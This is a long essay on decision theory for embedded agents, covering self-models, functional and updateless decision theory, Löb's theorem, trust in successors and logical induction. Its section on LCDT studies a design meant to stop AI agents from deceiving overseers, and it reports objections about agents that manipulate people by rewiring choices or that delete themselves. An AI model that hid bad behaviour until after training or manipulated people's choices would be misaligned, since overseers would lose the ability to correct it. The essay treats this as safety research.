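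Information theory gives a measure of the loss. The mutual information between two variables, written I(X; Y), is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. The usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. According to the data-processing inequality, no way of summarising X can add information about Y:

I(f(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

The two sides are equal exactly when X gives no further information about Y once f(X) is known. The same inequality holds when both sides are conditioned on the act, and equality is then the sufficiency condition.

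### The class fee with and without memory

Suppose the person with the fee has a lasting disposition, either steady or weak, each with probability one half. Once she has paid for a class, a steady self attends with probability 0.9 and a weak self with probability 0.1. She cannot observe her disposition directly. Attending is worth 5 to her and the fee is 3, so she should pay when her probability of attending is above 0.6.

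She has paid for one class so far, and she went. That makes it more likely that she is steady:

P(steady | attended) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

P(attends next | attended) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Paying for the next class is therefore worth 0.82 × 5 − 3 = 1.1, so she should pay. A coarse node doesn't record the first class, so it assigns the next one a probability of 0.5. Paying then seems to be worth 0.5 × 5 − 3 = −0.5, which implies that she shouldn't.

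The figure of 0.5 is correct as an average. Among many people like her, half would attend in any given week, so checking each week separately would reveal no error in the coarse node. The error is that the model treats the weeks as independent. About 41 per cent of these people would attend both of two classes, but two independent nodes predict 25 per cent.

Before she learns anything, her uncertainty about her attendance at the second class is 1 bit. Knowing whether she attended the first reduces it by about 0.32 bits, to about 0.68. Knowing her disposition would reduce it by about 0.53 bits, so a full scan of her brain could add about 0.21 bits to what she learns from her record.

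Losing this information can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose that, before the first class, she is planning how to decide about the second. If she could learn her disposition, she would pay only if she were steady, for an average gain of 0.75. If she relies on whether she attended the first class, her average gain is 0.55. With the coarse node, she never pays and gains 0. But losing information does not always change the decision. If the fee were 0.4, she should pay even if she knew she was weak, since her expected benefit would be 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and all three methods would lead to the same choice. A model that meets the sufficiency condition is good enough for any decision that depends on Y, which is more than she needs for one decision.

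Deleting the disposition would have done less damage than replacing it with a coarse node. Under Spohn's rule for reduction, deleting it would add an arrow from the first attendance to the second, and that arrow would carry the 0.82. Because the coarse node stays in the graph as the supposed source of each act, the model already seems to represent her mind, and modellers have no reason to notice that the arrow is missing.

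The obvious repair is to let each attendance depend on the one before. That helps after one class but not always after two:

| Last two classes | Probability from both | Probability from the last only | Coarse node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended both | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Missed, then attended | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Attended, then missed | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| Missed both | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.5 |

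If she missed one class and attended the next, the evidence cancels out and she should not pay. Under a model that records only the last class, she would pay and lose 0.5 on average. The coarse node leads to a better decision in this case, but only by luck.

She doesn't need a detailed model of her brain to do better. Each attendance multiplies the odds that she is steady by nine, and each absence divides them by nine, so her record affects the odds only through the number of attendances minus the number of absences. A node that stored this one number would give the right probability after any record.

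In this model, her record is evidence about her disposition but does not change it. If a friend had made her go to the first class, her attendance would not have been evidence about her disposition, and 0.5 would still be the right figure for the second. People form habits, so a more realistic model might let attending make her steadier. The same attendance record can fit both models, but they have different implications for someone deciding whether to force herself to go once, because doing so could make her steadier only in the second model.

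### Dread, deposits and twins

A state of mind can have effects that do not pass through any act, and Spohn's graphs allow for this. Suppose that once she has paid, she will dread the class all week, whether or not she goes, and that the dread makes her worse off by 2. Paying is then worth 1.1 − 2 = −0.9, and she should keep her money. A node that has only the values "go" and "skip", and only one arrow, to her act, cannot represent the dread. She could subtract the 2 from the value of paying, but only if she had already thought about a state of mind that the model leaves out.

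A coarse node also leaves out the reasons for an act. Before her first class, her probability of attending is 0.5. A friend offers to hold a deposit worth 2 to her, which she will lose if she pays and then skips. If this would raise a weak self's chance of attending from 0.1 to 0.7 and leave a steady self's at 0.9, her overall chance would rise to 0.8. Ignoring the dread, the arrangement would be worth 0.8 × 5 − 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6. If she keeps the coarse node at 0.5, she instead calculates 0.5 × 5 − 3 − 0.5 × 2 = −1.5. The deposit looks like a pure loss because, in the model, nothing she does tonight can affect how her later self weighs the sofa against the class.

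She could re-estimate the node with the deposit in place, but she would need a new estimate for every change in her reasons, such as a better teacher or a longer bus ride. A model of what her later self will believe and want lets her work out the effect of a change she has never tried.

The remaining loss is information about how minds resemble each other. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) discusses an agent playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent with identical source code. For example, each agent might get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the model has a separate coarse node for each agent, with no connection between them, defecting is better by 1 whatever the opponent does. But the same code running on the same inputs gives the same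 act, so either both agents get 2 or both get 1. Two independent nodes that each cooperate half the time would predict different acts in half of all games, although the agents' acts never differ.

Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about how such a correlation should affect a choice. A model with two unconnected coarse nodes leaves out the correlation, so the disagreement cannot come up.

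### Choosing what to throw away

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of embedded agents, approaches these cases through a general account of abstraction. In his view, abstracting means throwing away information about a system while keeping enough to answer a chosen set of questions. For example, a street map leaves out potholes and power lines but still gives the distance to the station. Since any summary answers some questions correctly, the account needs a way to specify in advance which questions a summary should answer.

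Wentworth's proposal is that a good summary keeps whatever is relevant far away. Most of the detail in a system affects only its immediate surroundings, because noise in between wipes it out before it can reach anything else. The exact voltages inside a calculator make no difference to anyone reading the screen, except through the digits that appear there. If X is the detailed state and Y is anything far enough away, a good summary satisfies

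P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

This is the sufficiency condition without the act. When a model summarises several systems at once, the details it omits about one system must also be independent of those it omits about the others, given all the summaries.

A coarse node often passes this test when someone is modelling a stranger, because what the stranger was thinking on the way to class has usually made no difference to anyone else by the following week. But the modeller's own later self is not far away in Wentworth's sense. Next week's brain develops directly from tonight's and keeps much of its detail, including memories, habits and half-formed plans, because noise does not wipe these out. A coarse node therefore fails the test for a later self.

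Copies fail the test for a similar reason. In *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, Wentworth considers two instances of an agent running from the same source code. Calling a running program an agent is already an abstraction, since it leaves out the program's loops, function calls and arithmetic. Those details match in the two instances, so they are not independent given the summaries. A boundary drawn around one instance alone is therefore a bad abstraction, and a valid one has to treat the two together. Wentworth hopes that description alone can lead to something close to the conclusion that each instance should act as though it were choosing for both.

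The argument shows clearly why two separate nodes are a mistake, but it may not settle how to choose. A graph with a common cause above both agents also accounts for the matching details, and a causal decision theorist can use that graph and still defect.

A model for making decisions must also show what would happen if the agent changed something. Suppose that a pep talk and a deposit would each make her inclined to go next week. Both set the coarse node to the same value, but the effect of the pep talk may be gone by the week after, while the deposit still applies. The consequences of setting the node to *go* therefore depend on how it was set. A summary like this can be accurate enough for forecasting but too vague for planning. Belle's *Abstracting Probabilistic Models* defines when a simplified probabilistic model is consistent with a detailed one, and separately treats the case in which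 the simplified model is missing critical information. A coarse node with no memory is missing such information whenever the disposition matters.

### A node for the output of a computation

Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory repairs the model of copies by adding a new kind of node, which represents the unknown output of a computation. An agent may know exactly what a computation is without knowing its output, as most people know what 37 × 43 means before they work it out. Arrows run from the node to everywhere the computation takes place, including the agent, a copy of her and a predictor who works through her reasoning. To compare her options, she sets the node to each possible output and calculates what follows.

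Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky later developed with Nate Soares, keeps this idea. It recommends cooperating in the twins' Prisoner's Dilemma, since setting the node to "cooperate" changes both acts. *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz's critical review, explains that the theory's defenders think we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it works out for the agent. Agents who cooperate with their copies do better than those who defect, so the defenders count cooperating as rational and conclude that the standard theories are wrong.

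The new node restores the correlation between minds that run the same computation. It can also restore some persistence over time, if next week's self will go through the same reasoning as tonight's. But a later self who is tired or has new information is not running quite the same computation on the same inputs, and the theory alone does not specify how similar two computations must be to share a node. The dread is still missing unless it is part of the output, because programs that compute the same answer can differ in other ways, such as how much heat they produce.

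Most of the difficulty is in saying what else would be different if a computation gave another output. Suppose an agent's program tests whether 91 is prime and acts on the result. It finds that 91 is 7 × 13 and reports that 91 is not prime. To evaluate the other option, the agent has to suppose that the same program reports that 91 is prime. It is unclear whether 7 × 13 is still 91 under that supposition, or whether a second program that looks for factors by another method would also change its answer. Nobody can change one fact of arithmetic and leave the rest in place, in the way that someone can turn on a sprinkler without changing the season.

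MacDermott and colleagues call this an epistemic problem: nobody can yet say how an agent would find out what the theory requires her to know. For causal decision theory, they can describe a suitable experiment. An experimenter finds many similar agents facing the same problem, assigns them acts at random, ensures that no predictor could have foreseen the assignments, and records the results. No comparable experiment changes what a piece of code computes everywhere at once. They conclude that functional decision theory needs something like a formal theory of logical causation, and that no adequate one exists.

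### Policies and mechanisms

Another repair keeps ordinary causation and adds a node for the agent's policy, the rule for what she does in response to each thing she might observe. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, argues for a policy-based version of causal decision theory. He thinks the agent should evaluate her policy because predictors and simulations respond to how she would act in a given situation. Oddly, an agent who follows this theory refuses to take account of certain observations when choosing. Barnett defends this as a virtue in an agent who needs to give others reliable assurances. He also recognises that it is not obvious what a policy is or when it comes into existence, so the policy node needs interpreting.

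Mechanised causal graphs include policy nodes systematically. In the version MacDermott and colleagues use, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, whose value sets the probabilities for that variable given its other parents. The mechanism of an act is the agent's decision rule. A prediction's mechanism can depend on that rule, which explains how the prediction can match the act without either causing the other.

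The graphs also separate updatelessness, which means choosing a whole decision rule and ignoring what one has already observed, from another idea that functional decision theory combines with it. Consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. On average, an agent who chooses after looking wins $11,000, while an agent who follows the rule of leaving the thousand whenever she sees the million wins $990,010.

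The other idea is logical causation, and the twins show why it matters separately. Changing the agent's decision rule could mean changing what the source code produces only on her machine. The twin's rule then stays the same, the shared code is merely a common cause, and the agent should defect even if she is choosing a whole rule. It could also mean changing what the code produces wherever it runs, in which case the twin's rule changes with hers and she should cooperate. The two readings require different graphs, and the description of the problem is compatible with both.

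MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an agent could do without a theory of logical causation, which is still missing, by conditioning on her decision rule instead of intervening on it. She would then need to know only how decision rules correlate with outcomes. They think this updateless form of evidential decision theory differs from functional decision theory only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, and is probably an adequate substitute. Causal decision theorists will object that this theory still treats good news as a reason to act.

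Mechanism variables suit the class fee well. Her lasting disposition is a mechanism because its value sets her probability of attending at 0.9 or 0.1. In a graph for two classes, each attendance would have its own mechanism, and an arrow from the first mechanism to the second would restore the 0.82. The graph could also include a mechanism that sets her utilities, with an arrow to her decision rule, so that a deposit would change what she does. MacDermott and colleagues do not build such a graph. They consider agents with only one decision, and leave out the mechanism for utility because they do not need it for their examples.

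Even a full mechanised graph would leave out some side effects. A decision rule specifies only what she would do in each situation. Two people who would go to class in the same circumstances have the same rule, even if only one of them would dread it. An arrow out of the rule could represent the effects of being someone who would go, but the dread has to be represented by a separate variable.

### Cutting the link to one's later selves

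*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* treats the loss of information about later selves as a safety feature. LCDT ("Lonely CDT", where CDT is causal decision theory) is meant to remove any incentive for artificial agents to deceive people. The agent starts with an accurate causal model of its situation. When it makes a decision, it cuts the last arrow in every path from its own act to a decision by another agent or by its own later self. It therefore plans as though nothing it does now could affect what anyone decides, itself included. It still needs probabilities for those decisions, and it calculates them from a fixed prior over its own present act.

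In one of the post's test cases, an agent earns a point each time it correctly imitates a human's choice, over many rounds. In the last round, the human will copy the agent if every earlier imitation was wrong, and will otherwise choose at random. A match in that round is worth so much that a causal decision theorist would get all the earlier rounds wrong on purpose. An LCDT agent believes it can't influence the human's last choice, so it imitates as well as it can in every round. The intended benefit is that an agent's bad behaviour shows up during training, where people can correct it, because the agent sees no point in hiding it until later.

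LCDT also has a clear drawback, which the post acknowledges. An LCDT agent wouldn't ask someone to open a door, because it believes that asking makes no difference. If its reward comes from a person's judgement of its work, it is indifferent between doing the work well and doing it badly. According to the post, such agents could still be useful as imitators, because an imitator only has to match what someone would do.

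Applied to the class, the rule has a strange result. Suppose that she has attended one class, so that she will decide to go to the next with probability 0.82 if she pays and will not consider going if she doesn't. Let *q* be her prior probability of paying. After the cut, next week's decision to go has a fixed probability of 0.82*q*, whatever she does tonight. She still knows that she can't get in without paying, so:

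EU(pay) = 0.82*q* × 5 − 3 = 4.1*q* − 3

This is above zero only when *q* is more than about 0.73. She should therefore pay if she already expected to, but keep her money if she thought paying was as likely as not. The post says it is unclear how an agent should arrive at such a prior, but that the prior makes no difference in its test cases. It does make a difference when the agent and a later decision-maker both influence the same outcome, as they do in most plans with more than one step. The choice of prior then determines how short-sighted the agent is. A commenter says that an agent whose prior is that it will do nothing from now on will never start a long project, while one that expects to carry on as usual can start the project and rely on its later self to finish.

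Joe Collman objects in the discussion below the post that the altered model is incoherent. Suppose that an LCDT agent is considering whether to burn someone's kite. The owner might move the kite left or right, or wave his arms in anger, and the agent has to keep the probabilities of those choices the same whether or not it burns the kite. If it burns the kite, it therefore predicts that he will probably steer a kite that no longer exists. Another commenter replies that a causal model always produces some answer, and imagines the man going through the motions of flying with a loose string in his hand. The agent can still calculate, but the answers may be useless for deciding what to do. A defender of the proposal accepts the incoherence, arguing that it appears only while the agent is deciding and does not affect what the agent learns about the world.

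Collman also describes an agent that deletes itself to free some disk space, because it assumes that its later self will make the same choices either way. The defender answers that this would happen during training, where people could see and correct it. That answers a worry about deception, but it doesn't make the agent competent, because the agent will still accept any amount of harm to its later self's choices for a trivial gain elsewhere.

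Other objections suggest that the cut doesn't fully prevent manipulation either. An agent that cannot influence which of two buttons someone presses can still rewire the buttons so that either choice has the effect it wants. An LCDT imitator that simulates a person accurately enough may also contain something that counts as an agent, and it would then misjudge the effects of adjusting its own simulation. The defender concedes that this is a real concern.

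LCDT also depends on the model representing a person as a single node labelled as an agent. If a more detailed model represents the person as a large network of cells, none of which is an agent, there is no decision node to cut and LCDT's guarantees disappear, as the post acknowledges. One commenter imagines such an agent concluding that it could never influence a person, but that it has found some inputs to a biological neural network that produce useful results. The post proposes training the agent to copy people's habit of seeing agents almost everywhere, so that it would tend to label too many nodes as agents rather than too few.

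## Why an agent cannot fully predict itself or a more capable successor

A coarse node loses information about a later self, and there is a limit to how much detail an agent can add to it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that modelled its environment in every detail would have to model itself in every detail too, and the self-model alone would be as big as the whole agent. "An agent can't fit inside its own head", they write. Whether that is true depends on what the self-model has to contain.

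### Describing oneself and simulating oneself

A program can contain a complete description of itself. It can store a quoted copy of its own instructions, which tell the computer to print the quoted text twice, once as instructions and once in quotation marks. The output is the whole program, and programmers call such a program a quine. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) relies on a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene that generalises this trick. For any computable procedure *f* that turns one program into another, some program *e* behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does. In practice, a programmer can write any program as though it could read its own source code.

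An agent's complete running state is harder to fit in its own memory. Suppose an agent has *n* bits of memory, and so 2ⁿ possible states. If it reserves only *m* of those bits for a model of its whole state, the model can take only 2ᵐ values, so some different states must share a value. An agent might be able to compress a very regular state, but no compression method works for every state. If the model takes up all *n* bits, no memory is left to model the rest of the world.

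Time also limits self-prediction. Suppose an agent will act at step 1,000 and simulates itself one step at a time to find out what it will do. If each simulated step takes at least one real step, the simulation cannot reach step 1,000 before the agent does, so the result comes too late. The simulated agent would also have to simulate itself, which starts a regress like the one that seemed to threaten Spohn's reflexive models.

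But an agent can sometimes predict itself without a simulation. If a program counts to a billion and then returns "ten", anyone who reads the code can predict the output without counting. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent might know the exact laws and starting conditions of its universe but be able to work out only some of the consequences. The size argument therefore rules out an agent running a complete copy of itself, but not correctly predicting one particular act.

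### Doing the opposite of a prediction

A second argument, which logicians call a diagonal argument, covers shortcuts as well. Suppose an agent has a method for predicting whether it will take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and the method always gives an answer before the agent acts. The agent applies the method to its own source code and then takes the bill the method did not predict, so the method is wrong however clever it is.

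An observer with more time can still predict this agent perfectly by running its code without telling it the result. Demski and Garrabrant compare the agent to someone mapping a road under construction, when the builders will read the map and build the road somewhere else. The map can be accurate only if the builders don't read it. An agent that ignores predictions, or goes along with them, can also predict itself correctly. But a powerful predictor can steer an agent that goes along with predictions by choosing which of several self-fulfilling ones to announce.

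The diagonal argument therefore gives some support to the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction, but only for agents that might respond to a prediction by doing something else. It also assumes that the prediction method must give a definite answer. A method that may answer with probabilities can avoid the contradiction, as reflective oracles do by randomising.

### A clone that cannot look ahead

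Software agents can already simulate their own future behaviour, but their designers have to stop the regress of simulations within simulations somewhere. *Reflexive anticipatory reasoning by BDI agents* (Hübner, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for BDI agents, programs organised around beliefs, desires and intentions. A developer gives each agent a library of plans and an order of preference among them. In the main example, an agent crosses a grid by always moving to the free square nearest its destination. When a wall blocks its way, it steps right, then finds that the best move is back to the left, and repeats this forever.

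Before acting, the improved agent puts a clone of itself into a simulator. The clone chooses its moves just as the agent does, except that it cannot run a simulation of its own. If the clone returns to a square it has already visited, the agent knows that its usual strategy will fail. It can then give up or search the developer's other options for a detour that leads to a square from which its usual strategy works. For a single straight wall, the results were:

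| What the agent does | Reaches its destination? | States examined | Moves made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks ahead | No | – | No end |
| Foresees failure and gives up | No | 10 | 0 |
| Turns aside as early as possible | Yes | 8,414 | 15 |
| Turns aside midway | Yes | 6,415 | 15 |
| Turns aside as late as possible | Yes | 2,578 | 19 |

Turning aside late took less than a third as much computation as turning aside early, though the route was four moves longer. But for a U-shaped wall, turning aside early took the least computation. In the hardest grid, using the developer's knowledge to leave out the three moves that led away from the destination reduced the number of states examined by about 35 per cent.

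The simulation takes little computation because the clone follows one known strategy, so there is a single future to compute instead of a branching tree. It is useful because it correctly shows what would happen if the agent kept to its usual strategy, without foresight. But when the clone gets stuck, the real agent turns aside, so the simulation is wrong as a prediction of what the agent will do.

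The omission matters more when the environment changes, because the real agent, unlike the clone, will look ahead again after every move. Hübner and colleagues tested this with walls that appeared and vanished at random. The agent stopped simulating once its confidence in the predicted future fell below a set level. At a level of 0.9, with a wall changing in about one step out of ten, the agent crossed the grid within its computing limit in only 30 per cent of runs. An agent that moved at random whenever it foresaw trouble always got across, though by a longer route. When walls changed in more than about 40 per cent of steps, the random agent's routes were about as short as the simulating agent's, and it did no searching. These figures come from one kind of grid, but they give a practical reason to limit self-simulation even where it is possible.

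### How an agent can prove that it should take five dollars

The agents on the grid predict their usual behaviour by running it. An agent that instead reasons about its own source code by proof faces a stranger difficulty, which the five-and-ten problem illustrates. The agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money, so it should take the ten. But if it already knows that it will take the five, its expected utility given that it takes the ten is undefined, as in Spohn's treatment of the toxin puzzle.

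Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that uses proofs instead of conditional probabilities. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take five, I get *x*, and if I take ten, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. The agent can refer to its own source code by the quine method, and it knows the code of its universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes.

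Let P be the statement "if I take five, I get 5, and if I take ten, I get 0". It looks false, but the agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof short enough for the search to find.
2. The agent then finds it and takes the five, since 5 is greater than 0.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the ten. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
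5. So if P is provable, P is true.

Step 5 does not yet establish P. That takes a theorem which Martin Löb proved in 1955. Writing □P for "P is provable", the theorem is:

□(□P → P) → □P

If a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P. The agent has just shown that a proof of P would make P true, so P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five, so more thought doesn't help.

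The proof of Löb's theorem uses the same kind of self-reference as a quine. Take a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P", and write □L for "L is provable". If L is provable, the system can prove both L and □L, and from these it can prove P. So □L implies □P. The theorem assumes that the system can prove □P → P, so the system can also prove that □L implies P. This is equivalent to L, so the system can prove L. It can then prove □L, and P follows.

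In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch uses the Riemann Hypothesis to explain why Löb's theorem is surprising. It seems safe to claim that if the hypothesis is provable, then it is true. But if mathematicians could prove that claim within their system, Löb's theorem would give them a proof of the hypothesis itself, even if it were false. Critch also proves a version for searches that stop at a fixed length of proof, so the problem also applies to agents with limited time.

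The same loop can also produce cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies the bounded form of Löb's theorem to a program that cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. When the program meets a copy of itself, a proof of cooperation would make both copies cooperate. The theorem implies that if the search is long enough, both copies find such a proof and cooperate. Which self-fulfilling statement an agent proves depends on how its rule responds to proofs.

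Demski and Garrabrant admit that their agent is slightly rigged, because it takes the ten by default and only a proof can make it take the five. A fairer agent would act on the first proof it found about the consequences of both acts. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the ten, since the correct proof is very short. But if the universe had more complicated code that did the same thing, the correct proof would be longer while the spurious one stayed about the same length, so the agent would find the spurious proof first.

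### Repairs and their costs

People have no trouble taking the ten. Someone who knows she will take it might predict something absurd about taking the five, such as that she would have to be blind, but this does no harm because she still ranks the five below the ten. When an agent is taking the five, its absurd prediction is about the ten, and that prediction keeps it from taking the ten. In the discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's post *Decision Theory* (2018), one commenter suggests that an agent should just read its code, see that it takes the ten, and stop there. Another replies that an agent can't rely on this before it has decided, because its analysis might equally have returned "five", and it needs a way to respond to that answer too.

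No agent can be sure that its hardware will work, but adding this uncertainty to the model makes the conditional probabilities defined without making them sensible. Suppose that an agent almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Going right is then evidence of damage and the trouble it would bring, so the agent goes left, even if the right-hand path leads to a fortune.

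A stronger repair makes the agent actually take each act now and then, at moments it cannot foresee. If it takes the ten one time in a hundred, it will learn that the ten pays 10. This method, called epsilon-exploration, has costs of its own:

- Some acts are irreversible. As Garrabrant notes in the discussion, an agent that tries everything will sooner or later try shutting itself off.
- An act done at random can have different consequences from the same act done as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a security guard whose employer can read his character. A single random theft might go unpredicted and unpunished, but if he were disposed to steal, nobody would hire him.

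A commenter called Gurkenglas proposes keeping the chance of exploring infinitely small. This would block the spurious proof. With a chance of 0.01, for example, an agent that believed the ten paid nothing would take the five 99 per cent of the time and expect 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, but it would average 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 10 = 5.05. Acting on the belief would no longer make it true, so Löb's theorem would not apply.

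Garrabrant replies that a source of randomness that affects only the agent's act already amounts to a causal intervention, so the repair works by truncation. The repair also brings back the old difficulty with copies. He describes twins with the same code who both face the five-and-ten problem and get nothing if they choose differently. If each can prove that the other takes the five, each should take the five, and the circular reasoning returns, now through the twin. Gurkenglas answers that each twin has its own random device, so neither can prove what the other will do. The disagreement is then about whether the twins' randomness is independent, which the agents cannot settle by reading their code.

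The last repair uses the diagonal argument as a defence. Under the "chicken rule", an agent that proves it will do something does something else. A consistent agent therefore never proves what it will do before it acts, and it can then prove the correct statements, that the five pays 5 and the ten pays 10. The rule can fail if the search for proofs misses some of them. Garrabrant points out that a program might miss the proof of "I take five" but find one of "I take five and 1 + 1 = 2", in which case the rule would not block the spurious argument.

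A willingness to defy proofs creates a different trap, the troll bridge problem, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains. In one version, a troll will blow up a bridge if an agent crosses it while the agent's proof system is inconsistent. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only if its system had also proved something incompatible with its rule, so the system would be inconsistent and the troll would blow up the bridge. A proof that crossing leads to an explosion would therefore guarantee its own conclusion, and by Löb's theorem the agent can find such a proof. As a result, the agent never crosses, even though the troll would let a consistent agent cross safely.

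None of these repairs gives an agent a general way to work out, from inside the problem, what would happen if it acted differently. Demski and Garrabrant think this looks easy to us because we view the problem from outside. When we describe a decision problem and then ask which agent would do well in it, we have already left a gap in our description of the world for the agent to fill. Truncation leaves the same kind of gap, and the modeller has to decide where to put it.

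### Trusting a better reasoner

An agent also can't fully predict later selves that will know more than it does now. The person with the fee can forecast whether she will go to the class, but not in detail what she will think afterwards, or she would already know what the class teaches. The same is true of any successor, meaning a later version of the agent or an agent it builds, whose choices it must rely on without making them. If the agent could work out each of those choices in advance, it would gain little from the successor's better reasoning.

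Demski and Garrabrant use the term Vingean reflection for trusting a future self to apply its intelligence to one's goals when one cannot predict exactly what it will do. Their example is someone who plans a driving route through an unfamiliar city but leaves the details to the self who will be driving. This trust has to rest on general facts about the successor, such as what it is trying to achieve and how it reasons.

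Classical decision theory cannot represent such trust, because it assumes that agents know every logical consequence of their beliefs. If such an agent knows that its future self will choose the best act, it also knows which act that is. An ordinary agent cannot avoid the problem by choosing all its later responses now, because its earlier, less capable self would have to compare all the possible policies. With ten possible observations and two acts available after each, there are already 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies.

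### Why a proof system cannot vouch for itself

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that act only on proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes their set-up as a sequence of agents, each of which proves that creating the next one will achieve a goal G. Suppose the first agent wants to build a successor with the same goal, rule and axioms. The successor will do an act *b* only if it has proved that *b* leads to G. The first agent must still infer "*b* leads to G" from "my successor has proved that *b* leads to G". It must do this for every act the successor might choose, before either of them knows which act that will be.

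Löb's theorem blocks this step. The first agent can prove "if my system proves that *b* leads to G, then *b* does lead to G" only for acts that it can already prove lead to G. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) makes the general point that a proof system can prove its proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can already prove that statement. If the agent's system could prove such a conditional for every sentence, it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. The Löbian obstacle is that a consistent system that can reason about its own proofs cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

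The obstacle does not arise if the successor gives the first agent its proofs. The first agent can then check each proof as it arrives, which is much easier than finding one. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests a similar solution, in which the second agent is allowed to think but not act. An agent that rewrites itself might do the equivalent by limiting which parts of its code it can change. The drawback is that the first agent has to approve every act, so the successor can't respond to anything faster than the first agent can check.

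The first agent could also give its successor weaker axioms. With the extra axiom "everything arithmetic proves is true", an agent can trust proofs in arithmetic, but not all proofs in its own extended system. Each generation would therefore need weaker axioms than the one before, even if the first agent wanted its successors to reason better. If it started with ten extra axioms of this sort, none would be left after ten generations.

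The obstacle also affects theories of belief that don't involve successors. Many models in game theory and philosophy assume that an agent never believes a contradiction and believes this about herself. Since she takes "I believe a contradiction" to be false, she also believes the conditional "if I believe a contradiction, it is true". If she can also form sentences about her own beliefs, Löb's theorem implies that she believes a contradiction. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds inconsistencies like this in several standard logics of knowledge and belief, and proposes two replacements that avoid them.

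### Putting a task off forever

An agent might respond to the obstacle by trusting its successors without proof. Demski and Garrabrant warn that such agents tend to be consistent but unreliable, and may put tasks off forever because they can always do them later. They call this the procrastination paradox.

Suppose that an agent's only goal is for someone to press a button, no matter when. It will live forever, and each morning it can press the button or wait. It waits whenever it is sure that the button will be pressed later. On the first morning, it reasons that tomorrow's self has the same goal and will wait only if it is sure that the button will be pressed after that. It also trusts that anything tomorrow's self is sure of is true. It concludes that the button will be pressed either tomorrow or later, so it waits. Every later self reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

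Nothing that happens on any one day contradicts the agent's belief, because the button might still be pressed the next day, so the agent can be consistent and still be wrong. Unlike the selves of the naive person who kept putting off her report, the agent's selves all want the same thing and know it.

A deadline removes the problem. If the agent knew that it would shut down after thirty days, its self on the thirtieth day would have no later self to rely on and would press the button. The earlier selves could then correctly rely on that self. Without a deadline, each self is confident that the button will be pressed only because the next self is confident, and no particular self can be counted on to press it. A satisfactory account of trust has to let an agent rely on reasoning it has not checked, while ruling out confidence that rests only on the confidence of later selves.

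### Beliefs about later beliefs

Proof may be the wrong standard. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that an agent must assume many things about its environment, including that its own memory is reliable, before it can prove anything about its actions, so its proofs about the world are no more reliable than a statistical calculation. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, which suggests that an agent could trust its successors to a high degree without claiming proof that they are right.

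Logical induction is the most developed theory of such reasoning. Garrabrant and four co-authors introduced it in 2016 as a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the statement is true. The prices must not allow any trader with an efficiently computable strategy to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The condition is restricted to such strategies because a bettor who knew every consequence of the axioms could make money from any realistic reasoner.

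Two of their results concern later beliefs. In the long run, today's price for a statement approaches today's expectation of its price on a later day. If a reasoner thinks that more computation is equally likely to move a price to 0.9 or to 0.1, the price today should be about 0.5. The second result is closer to trust:

P(φ | my later probability for φ is above *p*) ≳ *p*

On the supposition that its later self will give φ a probability above 0.9, the reasoner now gives φ a probability of at least about 0.9. It doesn't need to know how the later self will reach that figure. If today's prices kept ignoring what later prices would show, a trader could exploit the difference. (The exact theorem replaces the sharp cut-off at *p* with a gradual one.)

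The theory also covers statements that cannot be reliably predicted. One example is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below one half. A price clearly below one half makes the sentence true, so the price is too low, and a price clearly above one half makes it false, so the price is too high. As the reasoner develops, the price of such sentences approaches one half.

These results have serious limits when the reasoner has to choose an action. They hold in the long run, with no stated limit on how long that is. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport note in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that the early beliefs of a logical inductor (a reasoner that meets the condition) can be almost anything. This is a particular problem for updateless agents, which keep relying on those early beliefs.

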